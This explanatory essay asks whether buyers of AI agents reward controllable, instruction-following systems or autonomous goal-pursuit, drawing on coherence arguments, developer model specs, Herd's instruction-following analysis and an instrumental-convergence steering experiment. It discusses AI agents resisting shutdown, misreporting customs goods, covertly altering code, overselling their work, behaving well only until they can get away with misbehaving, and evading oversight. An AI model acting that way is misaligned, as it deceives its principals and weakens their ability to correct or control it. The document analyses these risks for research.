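# What buyers of AI reward: control and predictability, or autonomous pursuit of goals

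## Two kinds of coherence, and what counts as evidence of demand

An AI agent is software, today usually a large language model with tools, that acts on behalf of a person or organization, called its principal. It might book travel, write code, answer customers or order stock. Companies compete to sell agents, and what buyers pay for shapes what the companies build.

Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about what kind of system competition will favor. Some expect it to favor systems with stable goals of their own, because they waste less effort than systems that work against themselves. Others think buyers have little use for an agent with its own agenda and pay for one that follows instructions, stays within limits and refuses predictably. Much of the dispute arises because the two sides use the word "coherence" to mean different things.

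### Expected utility and the gym membership

In the technical sense, an agent is coherent if its preferences are consistent enough that one can describe it as maximizing expected utility. A utility function is a numerical ranking: it gives each possible outcome a number, higher for better. For every action open to it, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, adds up the products, and takes the action with the highest total:

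EU(a) = Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome)

If utility is simply dollars, a coin flip for $100 has an expected utility of 50 and beats a sure $40.

Coherence arguments are arguments that an agent whose preferences do not fit this pattern can lose things it values and get nothing in return. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives the usual illustration in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021). A person prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. She will pay a little to swap her apple for a quince, a little more to swap the quince for a pear, and a little more again to swap the pear for an apple. She ends up with the fruit she started with and less money.

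Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives a case closer to the market for AI. An assistant offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to a $7 upgrade that adds morning classes, and later accepts a discount of $1 a week for using the gym only in the evenings. The user ends up paying $6 a week for a membership whose only extra is morning classes she can't attend.

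No single step looks foolish. The assistant wants its user to have a membership, to have a better one, and to keep her money. But it weighs these preferences differently from one comparison to the next. It paid $2 a week for the morning classes and then gave them up for $1. An assistant with one fixed price for the classes would have refused one of the two offers.

### Why coherence does not supply a goal

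Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that even if a very capable AI no longer makes such mistakes, it does not follow that it is pursuing a goal. Grace sets out his reasoning before replying to it. For a creature that twitches on the ground, one can write a utility function that gives 1 whenever the creature does exactly what it in fact does, given the whole history of the world up to that moment, and 0 otherwise. The creature maximizes that function perfectly. One can do the same for any behavior, including that of the gym assistant, which might simply like agreeing to things. Similarly, a traveler who pays to fly to Paris and back has spent money to end up where she began, but nobody thinks she has been cheated.

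The theorems assume that a system has preferences and describe how consistent preferences fit together. They don't establish what the preferences are about, or whether a given system has any. Someone who fears that advanced AI will pursue goals needs a further reason, based on how people build and select these systems.

Grace accepts the logic but replies that a consideration can make some behaviors more likely than others even if it rules none out, and that a system isn't coherent just because an outside observer can describe it that way. She compares two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but in the long run one expects the second couple to settle the quarrel and drive off. Similarly, if the gym assistant's inner workings really do trade the user's money against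 her classes unevenly, there is a reason to change it, even if an observer can neatly rationalize its purchases.

A system might correct its own incoherence, its designers or a selection process aimed at success might correct it, or more coherent systems might outcompete less coherent ones. Grace expects the resulting system to resemble the original, with less internal conflict. An agent that will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will more likely settle on a rate of twelve than develop an unrelated wish, such as to ride a dolphin. It will also pursue its goals more effectively because its actions no longer work against each other, much as a company gets further under one chief executive than under three who take turns undoing each other's plans.

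Nobody has measured how strong this pressure is. An AI Impacts page, also written primarily by Grace, lists four conditions for a system to reform itself: it must be able to detect the inconsistency, the likely losses must be large enough to bother with, the prospect of loss must motivate it, and it must be able to change its own preferences. According to the page, the pressure may often be too weak to matter. Humans have lived with it for a very long time and still choose inconsistently. Grace also concedes that it is unclear what inside a machine would count as a preference, as distinct from the behavior it produces.

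Buyers act on AI systems through the makers and through competition, but Grace says that she worked out only the case of a system correcting itself. She expects the other cases to be similar, which is doubtful. A maker who repairs the gym assistant may not care about consistency itself and may just want the assistant to stop wasting the user's money. AI Impacts acknowledges that when the correction comes from outside, it is less clear that coherence adds any motive beyond the outsider's wish to have the system's preferences match her own.

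Grace has an example that pulls the two motives apart. You refuse to pay $13 for a red ball. Your AI then goes out and buys you one for $15, because it is Tuesday and it values red balls more on Tuesdays. Nothing in the AI's preferences is inconsistent, since a red ball on Tuesday can be a different good from a red ball on Wednesday. But the two of you together have done worse than you could have, and you have every reason to get the AI changed. (In 2022 Grace went on to argue that economic incentives may favor systems that stop well short of maximizing a utility function.)

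### One assistant, two travelers

The red ball shows that a system can be consistent by its own standards and useless by yours. The reverse is possible too. Suppose a travel assistant has two flights to choose from. Flight A costs $300 and takes 10 hours; flight B costs $500 and takes 5. One client values her time at $100 an hour, another values his at $20. Counting time as a cost, the totals are:

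| Client's value of time | Flight A | Flight B | Better booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 an hour | $300 + $1,000 = $1,300 | $500 + $500 = $1,000 | B |
| $20 an hour | $300 + $200 = $500 | $500 + $100 = $600 | A |

The break-even point is $40 an hour, where both flights come to $700. A good assistant books B for the first client and A for the second.

If the assistant were booking those flights for itself, it would prefer B to A in the morning and A to B in the afternoon, and a ticket agent could exploit the reversal. Flight B saves five hours. In the morning, valuing its time at $100 an hour, the assistant would pay $450 to swap an A ticket for a B ticket. In the afternoon, valuing its time at $20 an hour, it would accept $150 to swap back, which would leave it with the original ticket and $300 poorer. With two clients, the same trades harm no one. The first client pays $450 for time she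 values at $500, the second accepts $150 for time he values at $100, and each is $50 better off. The bookings seem inconsistent only if two people's wishes are treated as one agent's.

In this sense the assistant has *principal-relative coherence*, meaning it consistently serves what its principal wants and changes its choices when the principal's wishes change. A system has *own-goal coherence* if it consistently pursues goals that it keeps whatever its principal says. An assistant that valued everyone's time at $100 an hour would have own-goal coherence. It would book B every time and no ticket agent could exploit it, but it would cost the second client $100 a trip.

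The obedient assistant also maximizes a utility function, which can be written as −(price + *v* × hours), where *v* is the value the current client places on an hour of their time. Utility maximization therefore doesn't distinguish the two assistants. They differ in where *v* comes from and whether it changes with the client.

The obedient assistant has to take *v* as given. If it tried to raise its score by any means, it could persuade the first client that her time is worth nothing, book flight A, and improve the score from −1,000 to −300. It would then be pursuing "satisfied clients" as a goal of its own. Serving a principal faithfully also doesn't guarantee consistent results, since a client who changes her mind every hour will get bookings that change every hour.

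Two leading developers have published descriptions of how their models should behave, and the descriptions differ. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) comes close to stating the principal-relative design outright. OpenAI writes that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that its models should not pursue that goal autonomously. They should instead follow a ranked set of instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even where some people would dislike the result. A few hard rules override anything a customer can ask for, but most are prohibitions, such as a rule against helping to build a bomb, and prohibitions don't give a system an outcome to bring about.

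Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgment. *Claude's Constitution* lists the model's principals as Anthropic, the businesses that build on the model, and end users, but it says that helpfulness does not mean naive instruction-following. Anthropic wants the model to have good values of its own, just as a person can have personal values and still be very good at her job. It thus deliberately seeks some own-goal coherence, but within a limit, since the model should not undermine legitimate human oversight even when it is confident that it is right. The company admits that relying on judgment rather than rules makes the model somewhat less predictable.

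Both documents describe what a seller set out to supply, so neither settles what customers prefer. OpenAI also acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match its description.

### Steerability and autonomy

A buyer can want steerability and autonomy separately, though people often confuse the two. Steerability is how reliably a system's behavior changes as its principal directs. Autonomy is how much the system does between one human decision or approval and the next.

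The travel assistant can have any mixture of autonomy and steerability. With a lot of both, it might watch fares for a month, then buy, cancel and rebook without asking anyone, but still switch to cheap flights as soon as the client says money is tight. With little of either, it might propose each booking and wait for a yes, but keep suggesting an airline the client has ruled out three times. A cautious client might like an assistant that asks before every purchase and takes correction well. The worrying combination is an assistant that spends for weeks unsupervised and ignores a new spending limit.

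A company may let its agents run for longer because they follow instructions, so longer runs alone do not show that it wants agents with their own goals.

OpenAI also treats the two separately. Its *Model Spec* (2025) describes the assistant as "fundamentally a tool" and ranks instructions by authority. Root rules, which nobody outside the company can override, come first, followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and finally guidelines that context can override implicitly. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. OpenAI writes that the ranking is "designed to maximize steerability and control for users and developers". Separate guidance on what a model may do unsupervised advises keeping side effects small and taking extra care over steps that are hard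 to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

The two properties interact. One of OpenAI's examples of a misunderstood task is a user who says "clean up my desktop" and finds that the assistant has deleted all the files. If the assistant had needed approval first, the user could have corrected the misunderstanding in a few seconds instead of losing her files. A system with more autonomy has to fill more gaps in its instructions by itself, so the buyer depends more on how well it tracks what she meant. More autonomy also makes the authorized scope more important, meaning the actions, systems and data that the principal has permitted for the task.

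OpenAI's document also makes an assumption about demand. The company gives developers wide latitude to restrict their products, trusting that those who restrict users too much will be less competitive in an open market. This is a reasonable guess about buyers, but the document contains no data to support it.

### Three kinds of evidence

A *stated preference* is what a buyer says she wants in a survey, interview or public announcement. The client who tells her assistant that her time is worth $100 an hour has stated one. Statements are the easiest evidence to collect and can be specific, but the speaker gives up nothing by making them. For example, few managers will say no if asked whether they want control over their AI systems.

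A *revealed preference* is one inferred from what people buy and which settings they choose. If the same client books for herself and keeps choosing flight A when flight B is also for sale, then she values her time at less than $40 an hour, whatever she told the assistant. This inference holds only if flight B was available and she knew how long each flight takes. For buyers of AI, one of these conditions is often not met. If a firm buys the most capable agent on the market, and nobody sells an equally capable one that takes direction better, the purchase doesn't show whether the firm would have paid more for that. A user who never changes a default setting may be content with it or may never have opened the menu.

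The remaining kind of evidence is a *requirement imposed by law or contract*. If the client's employer reimburses only the cheapest fare, her booking flight A doesn't show how she values her time, but it does show that somebody with power over the purchase cared enough to make a rule. Requirements can also create demand. A company that must pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to want control over the agent, even if its managers had never considered it before. But a contract term is imperfect evidence, because it may reflect the two sides' relative bargaining power more than what either side needed the system to do.

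## The argument that buyers will stop short of utility maximizers

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argued that buyers may not want utility maximizers. Grace sets out the usual argument that superhuman AI poses an existential risk ("x-risk"), meaning that it could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future, and lists the gaps she sees in it. That argument starts from the premise that superhuman systems will be goal-directed. One reason people give for this premise is that goal-directed behavior is useful, so companies will pay for it.

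Grace replies that "goal-directed" is a vague term, and that the kind of goal-directedness companies pay for may not make a system dangerous.

### From thermostats to mining empires

Utility maximization is the dangerous kind of goal pursuit because a maximizer has a reason to control anything that might improve the outcome it is after, which could include most of the world's resources. Goals that look compatible can still clash for this reason. In Grace's example, one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but if there isn't enough energy for both projects, they will fight over the energy.

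But a system can tend to bring about an outcome without taking every opportunity to do so. Grace calls such systems pseudo-agents. Strictly speaking, every goal-directed thing that exists is a pseudo-agent, because exact utility maximization takes more computation than any physical system can do. Systems differ in how close they come to it. An ordinary thermostat is very far from a maximizer, and one that also opens and closes the windows is slightly closer. A system that keeps your room at 68 degrees by upgrading your house, buying research, influencing your culture and building a mining empire is much closer.

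A weak pseudo-agent makes some outcome much more likely in its usual setting, but acts even less like a maximizer than a human does. It doesn't look for strange new routes to the outcome or rebuild itself to pursue the outcome more consistently. Grace imagines a household robot made of a huge number of reflexes such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". With enough well-chosen reflexes, the robot could reliably tidy a house, though it might be useless in an unfamiliar one. Nothing would push it to become more coherent unless one of its reflexes happened to lead it to think about improving itself.

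### Why a buyer might want less than the maximum

Grace's economic argument begins with the claim that buyers pay for goal-directedness because it automates strategy. A goal-directed system takes an objective and works out what needs doing. A system that isn't goal-directed can do much of the same thinking, but a person has to work out what the objective requires and ask the system for each piece.

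A weak pseudo-agent automates some strategy, though less than a maximizer would, so buyers who cared only about automating strategy would want systems as close to maximizers as they could get. But a maximizer pursues exactly the goal it has, and users are bad at stating their goals exactly.

Suppose a furniture maker tells an AI system to raise revenue when she really wants profit. She sells 100 tables a month at $300 each, and each costs $250 to make.

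| What the system does | Tables sold | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | $30,000 | $5,000 |
| Sends the usual newsletter | 110 | $33,000 | $5,500 |
| Cuts the price to $200 | 200 | $40,000 | −$10,000 |

A system limited to her usual promotions sends the newsletter, which leaves her slightly better off. A system that searches harder finds the price cut, which raises revenue much more but loses her $10,000 a month. The gap between revenue and profit hardly mattered when the system chose only among familiar options.

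People who fear maximizers think that even small errors in a powerful system's goal could be disastrous. Grace points out that if they are right, the same problem should show up earlier and on a smaller scale, in products that do things their users didn't expect. Buyers would then have a reason to avoid products that are too much like maximizers. She concludes that the market will probably favor a level of pseudo-agency that gets users much of what they want without side effects that outweigh the benefits.

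She also offers what she calls minor, anecdotal evidence from ordinary life. People tend to prefer dealing with others who carry out their roles predictably, and employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who try to advance the company in unforeseen ways. This preference depends on the job, though. A bank wants its tellers to follow the rules, but it may pay a great deal for a chief executive who doesn't wait for instructions. Employers seem to allow initiative where it is valuable and they trust the person using it, which suggests that buyers of AI won't all agree on how much they want.

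The argument also depends on how hard it is to convey a goal. A system that understood the furniture maker would have known that she didn't want to sell tables at a loss. The better AI systems get at working out what people mean, the less buyers have to fear from one that searches widely for ways to do it, and the weaker Grace's reason for expecting buyers to stop short of maximizers. But buyers would then be accepting a system that follows its principal's wishes rather than its own goals.

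Grace doesn't claim that economic incentives settle whether AI systems will be goal-directed. There are two other reasons to expect that they will be: training might produce such systems by accident, and incoherent systems might make themselves more coherent. She thinks both reasons point more toward utility maximizers than the economic one does. She says she doesn't know what kind of system machine learning most naturally produces, and guesses that present systems are more like the reflex-driven robot. She also doubts that a system correcting its own preferences would steadily approach a sensible utility function, since fixing one inconsistency can leave it with another just as bad.

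If she is right about the economics, AI systems will make movies, direct traffic and try to make Walmart profitable, and the world will look much as it does now. The Walmart system will plan and forecast because people trying to make Walmart profitable do that. It won't invent technology to manipulate everyone's brains, because its makers didn't include that in the pattern of behavior they gave it.

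In August 2022, Grace also described a milder possibility, in which demand is mostly for systems like GPT or the image generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about in the world. Companies have since put a great deal of effort into selling agents, and buyers do want systems that act. Her stronger claim, that buyers will stop well short of maximizers, doesn't depend on demand being mostly for systems that don't act.

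### The price of a mistake

A simple model shows when a buyer would choose a more autonomous system. Suppose a firm uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. For each batch of invoices, the firm can have a clerk approve every payment or let the agent pay by itself. Occasionally the agent deviates from what the firm wanted, at a cost of $10,000. The value of the agent to the firm is:

Net value = labor saved − (chance of deviation × loss × buyer's share of the loss)

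The figures below are invented. Close supervision saves only $60 of labor per batch, compared with $100 for high autonomy, because the clerk's time is expensive. But the clerk catches most mistakes.

| | Labor saved | Chance of deviation | Expected loss | Net value if the buyer bears the whole loss | Net value if the buyer bears 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close supervision | $60 | 0.1% | $10 | $50 | $57 |
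| High autonomy | $100 | 1% | $100 | $0 | $70 |

If the firm bears the whole loss, it should keep the clerk, because autonomy saves an extra $40 of labor but adds $90 of expected loss.

Two changes could make the firm switch. First, the agent could become more reliable. Once the chance of deviation under high autonomy falls below 0.5%, its net value rises above $50 and the clerk is no longer worth paying for. In that case, the firm gives the agent more autonomy because the agent does what the firm wants.

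The other change is that someone else could pay for the mistakes. If the firm bears 30% of the loss, high autonomy is worth $70 a batch to it and close supervision $57, even though the agent is no more reliable than before. The firm gains $13 a batch by dismissing the clerk, but the expected loss to other people rises from $7 to $70, so everyone taken together is $50 worse off. The firm does better with high autonomy whenever it bears less than about 44% of the loss, and liability law helps determine that share.

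Grace makes the same point without numbers. She expects buyers to choose more agency than would be best for society, because some of the side effects harm other people. But she sees no reason to think they will choose a very high level.

The model is less reassuring about very large losses, because a firm can't lose more than it owns. If a firm worth $1 million runs an agent that might do $1 billion of damage, it bears at most 0.1% of that loss, whatever its legal liability. The larger the possible loss, the smaller the share the buyer has a financial reason to consider. Buyers' caution could therefore keep agents from overpaying suppliers but do little to prevent a catastrophe, the outcome that most concerns the people Grace is answering.

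The model also assumes that autonomy changes only the chance of a mistake, but an agent with more freedom may make bigger mistakes. If an unsupervised mistake cost $20,000 instead of $10,000, the agent's risk of a mistake would have to fall below 0.25% before the firm let the clerk go.

### Hard tasks and the demand for initiative

The counterargument is that autonomy will eventually be worth far more than $40. People want AI systems to help them achieve their own goals. At first a person can direct the system closely, but once it is much more capable than she is, her decisions mostly slow it down. It is then efficient for her to hand over nearly all the decisions, and the system will look goal-directed even if nobody set out to build it that way.

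Suppose the task in the model is a research project, where close supervision saves $3,000 of labor and high autonomy saves $8,000. With the same risks and the same $10,000 loss, supervision is worth $2,990 to the buyer and autonomy is worth $7,900. She would choose autonomy even though it makes the agent ten times as likely to go wrong.

Goal-directed systems can also find solutions people wouldn't have thought of. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move that professional players had not expected and later admired. AlphaGo found the move by searching for ways to win, whereas a system confined to familiar routines would have played a more ordinary one. Searching for actions that lead to a goal is one of the few known methods by which AI systems exceed human performance.

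Grace's observation that employers dislike staff who pursue success in unforeseen ways may still hold, because a surprising move in Go can't affect anything except the game. A company looking for a drug would welcome a molecule that none of its chemists had considered, but not if the agent had obtained it by breaking into a competitor's servers. Buyers may want highly original results from an agent that treats other people and their property in conventional ways. Whether they can get both is a technical question.

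*Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?* answers pessimistically that passivity conflicts with usefulness. This page is on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superhuman AI. The page says that companies retrained some AIs to push harder when they behaved a bit lazily, and that companies will train for more initiative because harder problems, such as finding medical cures, require it. It also argues that a tendency to do useful work is difficult to separate from a tendency to persevere, and that separating them gets harder as tasks get more complicated.

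Companies retrained lazy models at their own expense, which is evidence about demand. It shows that they think customers want persistence, but not that customers want an agent that persists in goals they never gave it. An agent that stops halfway through a task is failing to follow instructions, and making it finish brings it closer to what its principal asked for. The worry is that an agent trained to overcome obstacles may come to treat its principal as an obstacle.

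If Anyone Builds It also argues that developers can't robustly give an AI any particular temperament, because they grow these systems through training rather than designing each part. If this is right, it undercuts the whole economic argument. Even if every buyer wanted weak pseudo-agents, they might not get them, because nobody would know how to make one that stays weak as it becomes more capable.

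Buyers may be able to get most of the benefit of autonomous agents without giving them long-term goals. A person could decide each morning what an agent should do, and the agent could plan and act until evening without any aims that extend to the next day. Such an agent would be very useful. This arrangement also fits Grace's argument that maximizers have a strong reason to gather power only if they care enough about the distant future. For example, someone who mainly wants to win a timed chess game shouldn't spend the game raising money to invest in better chess. However, a sufficiently capable system could do a lot of damage in a day, and some jobs, such as running a company, are hard to divide into days.

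### Why developers aim for instruction-following

Customers can only buy what developers choose to build, and developers have their own reasons to prefer obedient systems. Seth Herd writes about AI alignment, or how to make AI systems want what their makers intend. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), he argues that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, will probably aim mainly to follow instructions. He thinks developers are more likely to say their AGI is safe because it will do what they tell it than because it has good values.

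Part of the reason is commercial. A developer that found its model often ignored users' instructions probably wouldn't release it. Few people would subscribe to an assistant that did whatever was best for humanity instead of the task they gave it, such as fixing a spreadsheet.

Herd gives four further advantages of instruction-following. It is the default if AGI arrives soon, since developers already train for it. It lets the people who build an AGI keep control of it. It makes the AGI somewhat corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown, so developers needn't get everything right the first time. Developers can also instruct the AGI to be honest and to help align itself and its successors. Herd suspects that the wish to keep control also gives developers a motive to believe the approach will work.

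In the previous section's terms, Herd predicts that developers will aim for principal-relative coherence. But the principal that most concerns him is the developer, or a government that takes over from the developer, and its interests may differ from a paying customer's. A developer can sell a customer an obedient assistant while making sure that it obeys the developer first.

By 2025 Herd had become more confident that developers would try instruction-following and less confident that it would be easy. He describes four problems that could remain even if the training basically works.

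**A system focused on its current task can resist new instructions.** A system whose top goal is fetching the coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off or giving it a different task, because either would keep the coffee from arriving. Herd proposes that the top goal should instead be to follow future instructions. But the system can't follow them once it is shut down, so it would still have a reason to resist shutdown. He therefore suggests ranking three goals: shut down if told to, then stay open to new instructions, then carry out the latest one. He admits that this feels like a clumsy hack, but notes that current language models handle several ranked goals fairly well.

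**The system has to identify whose instructions count.** Someone might impersonate the principal, the principal might die, or a group of principals might disagree. Herd worries more about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its makers trained it to refuse. He sees no noticeable trend toward real resistance to jailbreaks in language models. More training to follow instructions could make this worse, since the model may also follow an intruder's instructions.

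**People may give terrible instructions.** An obedient system does foolish or malicious things when people ask for them. As more people control very powerful systems, it becomes more likely that one of those people will try to take power before someone else does. Herd thinks governments may have to limit how many people have such systems.

**Developers train for several things at once.** Today's models learn to follow instructions, predict text, refuse harmful requests and solve hard problems. Herd expects future systems to remember their experiences and conclusions. A system that reasons about how its goals fit together, and remembers what it decided, has in effect changed its goals. If its original goals conflict, it is hard to predict which goals it will end up with.

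Buyers would press developers to fix some of these problems much sooner than others. A company whose customer-service agent takes orders from any stranger with a clever prompt will complain quickly. It has much less reason to complain that the same model would help another customer do harm, because the harm falls on someone else. The slow drift that Herd describes might give buyers nothing to complain about for a long time.

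A commenter on Herd's post argued that obedience plus refusals won't be enough, because as AI becomes more capable, people will be able to ask it for more things that harm others, and no list of forbidden actions will cover them all. The commenter thinks a system must weigh the consequences for others itself, which requires good values as well as obedience. Herd replied that developers might try a mix of the two, but that losing corrigibility seemed a big enough drawback that they would keep instruction-following dominant. Relying on a model's judgment would also make its behavior somewhat less predictable for buyers, as Anthropic admits.

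Herd still thinks instruction-following may be the best realistic option. He would prefer a system whose only goal is to be corrigible, but he doubts that developers will switch to it from their current approach. He hopes an obedient AGI would be good enough to help people work out how to build one with good values.

### Disobedience that nobody notices

Market pressure alone might seem enough to make AI agents obedient. An agent that ignores instructions is worth less to customers, so its maker has a strong reason to fix it. If the maker can't, customers will keep complaining and the failure will be obvious. This reasoning assumes only that companies want to sell their agents, not that future agents will resemble today's.

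But a customer can punish disobedience only if she notices it, and she has little reason to punish it if it doesn't harm her. Suppose an importer has an agent fill in customs declarations, and the agent learns that shipments clear faster when it slightly misdescribes the goods. The importer never asked for this. She sees only that her goods arrive on time, and she may recommend the agent to her friends, which would reward it for breaking the rules.

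In the invoice model, suppose the firm bears the whole loss but notices only 30% of the agent's deviations. It will think high autonomy is worth $70 a batch and close supervision $57, when the true values are $0 and $50. The arithmetic is the same as when other people bore 70% of the loss, but here the firm bears all of it.

Fixing the deviations that buyers complain about could make the agent look better than it is. In 10,000 unsupervised batches, the agent deviates 100 times and the firm notices 30. Suppose the firm complains about those 30 and the maker eliminates every deviation of that kind. The firm now sees a perfect record and values the agent at $100 a batch. But 70 deviations remain, so the agent is actually worth $30 a batch, still less than the firm would get by keeping the clerk.

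A maker can test a fixed model thoroughly before selling it, but detection is harder if the model keeps learning on the job, because it may change after the tests. A model might also behave well only while it is too weak to get away with misbehaving. Customers would then reward its obedience until it stopped obeying, with no warning in the sales figures.

Some evidence suggests that problems are worse where work is hard to check. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, criticizes current AI models, mainly Anthropic's, for sloppy work and overselling. Its author often gives the models very hard tasks whose results take effort to check, and leaves agents running for long periods with full autonomy. The author thinks this use probably makes the problems more common, more visible or both.

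The problems may really be more common on such tasks, as one would expect if makers had mostly fixed the faults that customers can easily see. Or they may only be more visible there, in which case the same faults may go unnoticed in ordinary use. Either way, the evidence comes from an expert who was looking for problems and from impressions gathered from other people, so it can't be used to estimate how often ordinary customers encounter them.

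AI agents have misbehaved more seriously in staged tests. In 2026 Lynch, Hughes and colleagues described simulations in which agents covertly changed code and helped users commit fraud.

Few people can check an airplane or a bank's accounts for hidden defects, so they rely on inspectors, auditors and insurers. Companies could similarly test agents by planting tasks that have known answers and give the agent a chance to cheat. The objection is therefore strongest where each customer judges an agent only by her own results, and weaker where somebody has the money and skill to look for what customers miss. Even then, an importer who profits from false customs forms may not want to pay for the inspection.

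### Does steering get harder as models grow?

Detection helps only if a maker or buyer can change the behavior once they find it. Some theorists expect changing it to get harder as AI becomes more capable, because a more capable system will be better at pursuing its own ends and resisting interference. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) tested a small version of this question. Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different goals will adopt similar means, such as avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources, because those means are useful for almost any goal.

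Hoscilowicz used InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written scenarios designed to draw out behavior such as evading shutdown, hacking, self-replication and deception. He added one of two short suffixes to each prompt. One told the model to prioritize finishing its objective and to preserve its ability to act. The other told it to be transparent and comply with overrides, and forbade deception, resisting shutdown and copying itself. Another model, GPT-5.2, then judged whether each response proposed or endorsed such behavior.

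The models were Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each size came in three versions: Base, which had learned to predict text but had not been trained to follow instructions; Instruct, which had been; and Thinking, which its makers had optimized for longer reasoning. The table shows the percentage of usable responses that the judge flagged.

| Model | Suffix encouraging the behavior | Suffix forbidding it | Difference in percentage points |
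|---|---|---|---|
| 4B Base | 65.91 | 23.53 | 42.38 |
| 4B Instruct | 71.83 | 4.23 | 67.60 |
| 4B Thinking | 81.69 | 9.86 | 71.83 |
| 30B Base | 60.00 | 25.35 | 34.65 |
| 30B Instruct | 81.69 | 2.82 | 78.87 |
| 30B Thinking | 73.24 | 4.23 | 69.01 |

With a sentence or two of instruction, the large Instruct model went from misbehaving in about four-fifths of its responses to almost never misbehaving. The Base models changed much less, which suggests that models are so easy to steer because they are trained to follow instructions. This somewhat supports Herd's view that developers already have a workable method for producing obedience, at least in current models.

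Model size made little difference. With the forbidding suffix, the larger Instruct and Thinking models misbehaved slightly less than the smaller ones, the opposite of what one would expect if capability made models harder to control. But the percentages match counts out of 71 responses, so the difference is two bad responses versus three for the Instruct models, and three versus seven for the Thinking models. Hoscilowicz warns against reading anything into differences of a few percentage points.

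The larger models also refused more often. With the forbidding suffix, the large Instruct model refused on safety grounds in 19.72% of cases and the small one in 5.63%. For the Thinking models, the figures were 21.13% and 2.82%. Some of the good behavior therefore came from declining the task. A buyer might be happy with that if she could predict which tasks the model would decline, but the experiment didn't measure how predictable the refusals were.

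These results count against the simple claim that more capable models must be harder to steer, but they don't show much beyond that. Both model sizes are small by 2026 standards, and the models answered written scenarios rather than acting over days with real tools. Hoscilowicz compared only the two opposite suffixes, so the results don't show how the models behave when nobody mentions the subject, which is how most customers would use them. A model that follows a transparency instruction at the end of the prompt may still do things on a long task that its user never thought to forbid.

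The same responsiveness that helps a buyer also helps an attacker. Hoscilowicz distinguishes authorized steerability, where builders and legitimate users get the behavior they intend, from unauthorized steerability, where attackers get behavior the model is supposed to refuse. In his experiment, a short suffix could push the models in either direction. The problem is worst for open-weight models, because an attacker can download the parameters, as anyone can, and retrain the model to remove its refusals. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can prevent such retraining and watch for misuse, but its customers depend on the company to decide whose instructions the model follows.

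## InstructGPT and GPT-4o: what users' ratings reward

Hoscilowicz's Instruct models were easy to steer because of a kind of training that OpenAI turned into a product in January 2022, when it made InstructGPT the default for developers who build on its technology. InstructGPT is a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to do what the user asks. The training relied on people's ratings of the model's replies, so it gives some early evidence about what people reward.

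GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word in text from the internet, and it treated a request as text to continue. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) gives an example from Jan Leike, who worked on InstructGPT. If someone asked GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might explain theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. InstructGPT replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back so everyone could see them.

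### Three steps and forty contractors

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps of the training. First, contractors wrote good replies to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those replies. Some of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors wrote the rest.

Next, the contractors compared replies. For each of about 33,000 prompts they ranked between four and nine of the model's replies from best to worst. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, that gives any reply a score. If replies A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the reward model's prediction is:

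P(a contractor prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean that a contractor is equally likely to choose either response. If A scores one point higher, the contractor would choose it 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the contractors' rankings as well as possible.

In the last step, which did not involve the contractors, the language model replied to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the replies, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty kept the language model close to the version from the first step, because too much training on the score can produce replies that score well but aren't good.

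OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. It chose people who did well on a test of their sensitivity to different groups' preferences and their ability to spot harmful text. Most spoke English as their main language. They agreed with each other on which reply was better about 73% of the time.

The contractors preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion, more than 100 times as many. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors chose InstructGPT's reply 85% of the time. They still chose it 71% of the time when the researchers added examples to GPT-3's prompt to get it to follow instructions. InstructGPT also kept better to explicit limits, such as a maximum of two paragraphs. When a task required it to use only the text supplied, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

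The reinforcement learning that made the largest InstructGPT model more obedient also took only 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for the original training of GPT-3. A company trying to improve its product would get far more approval per dollar from this training than from building a bigger model.

But the contractors weren't buyers and didn't need the replies for anything. They followed instructions that OpenAI's researchers had written, so their ratings partly reflect what OpenAI told them to look for. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the result is less likely to have depended on the tastes of the first 40. Ouyang and colleagues still describe the model as aligned to a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, rather than to people in general.

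There is less evidence from customers. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced InstructGPT as the new default after developers had been able to try a test version for more than a year. OpenAI wouldn't have switched if those developers had hated it, but it published no figures on how many had chosen InstructGPT over GPT-3.

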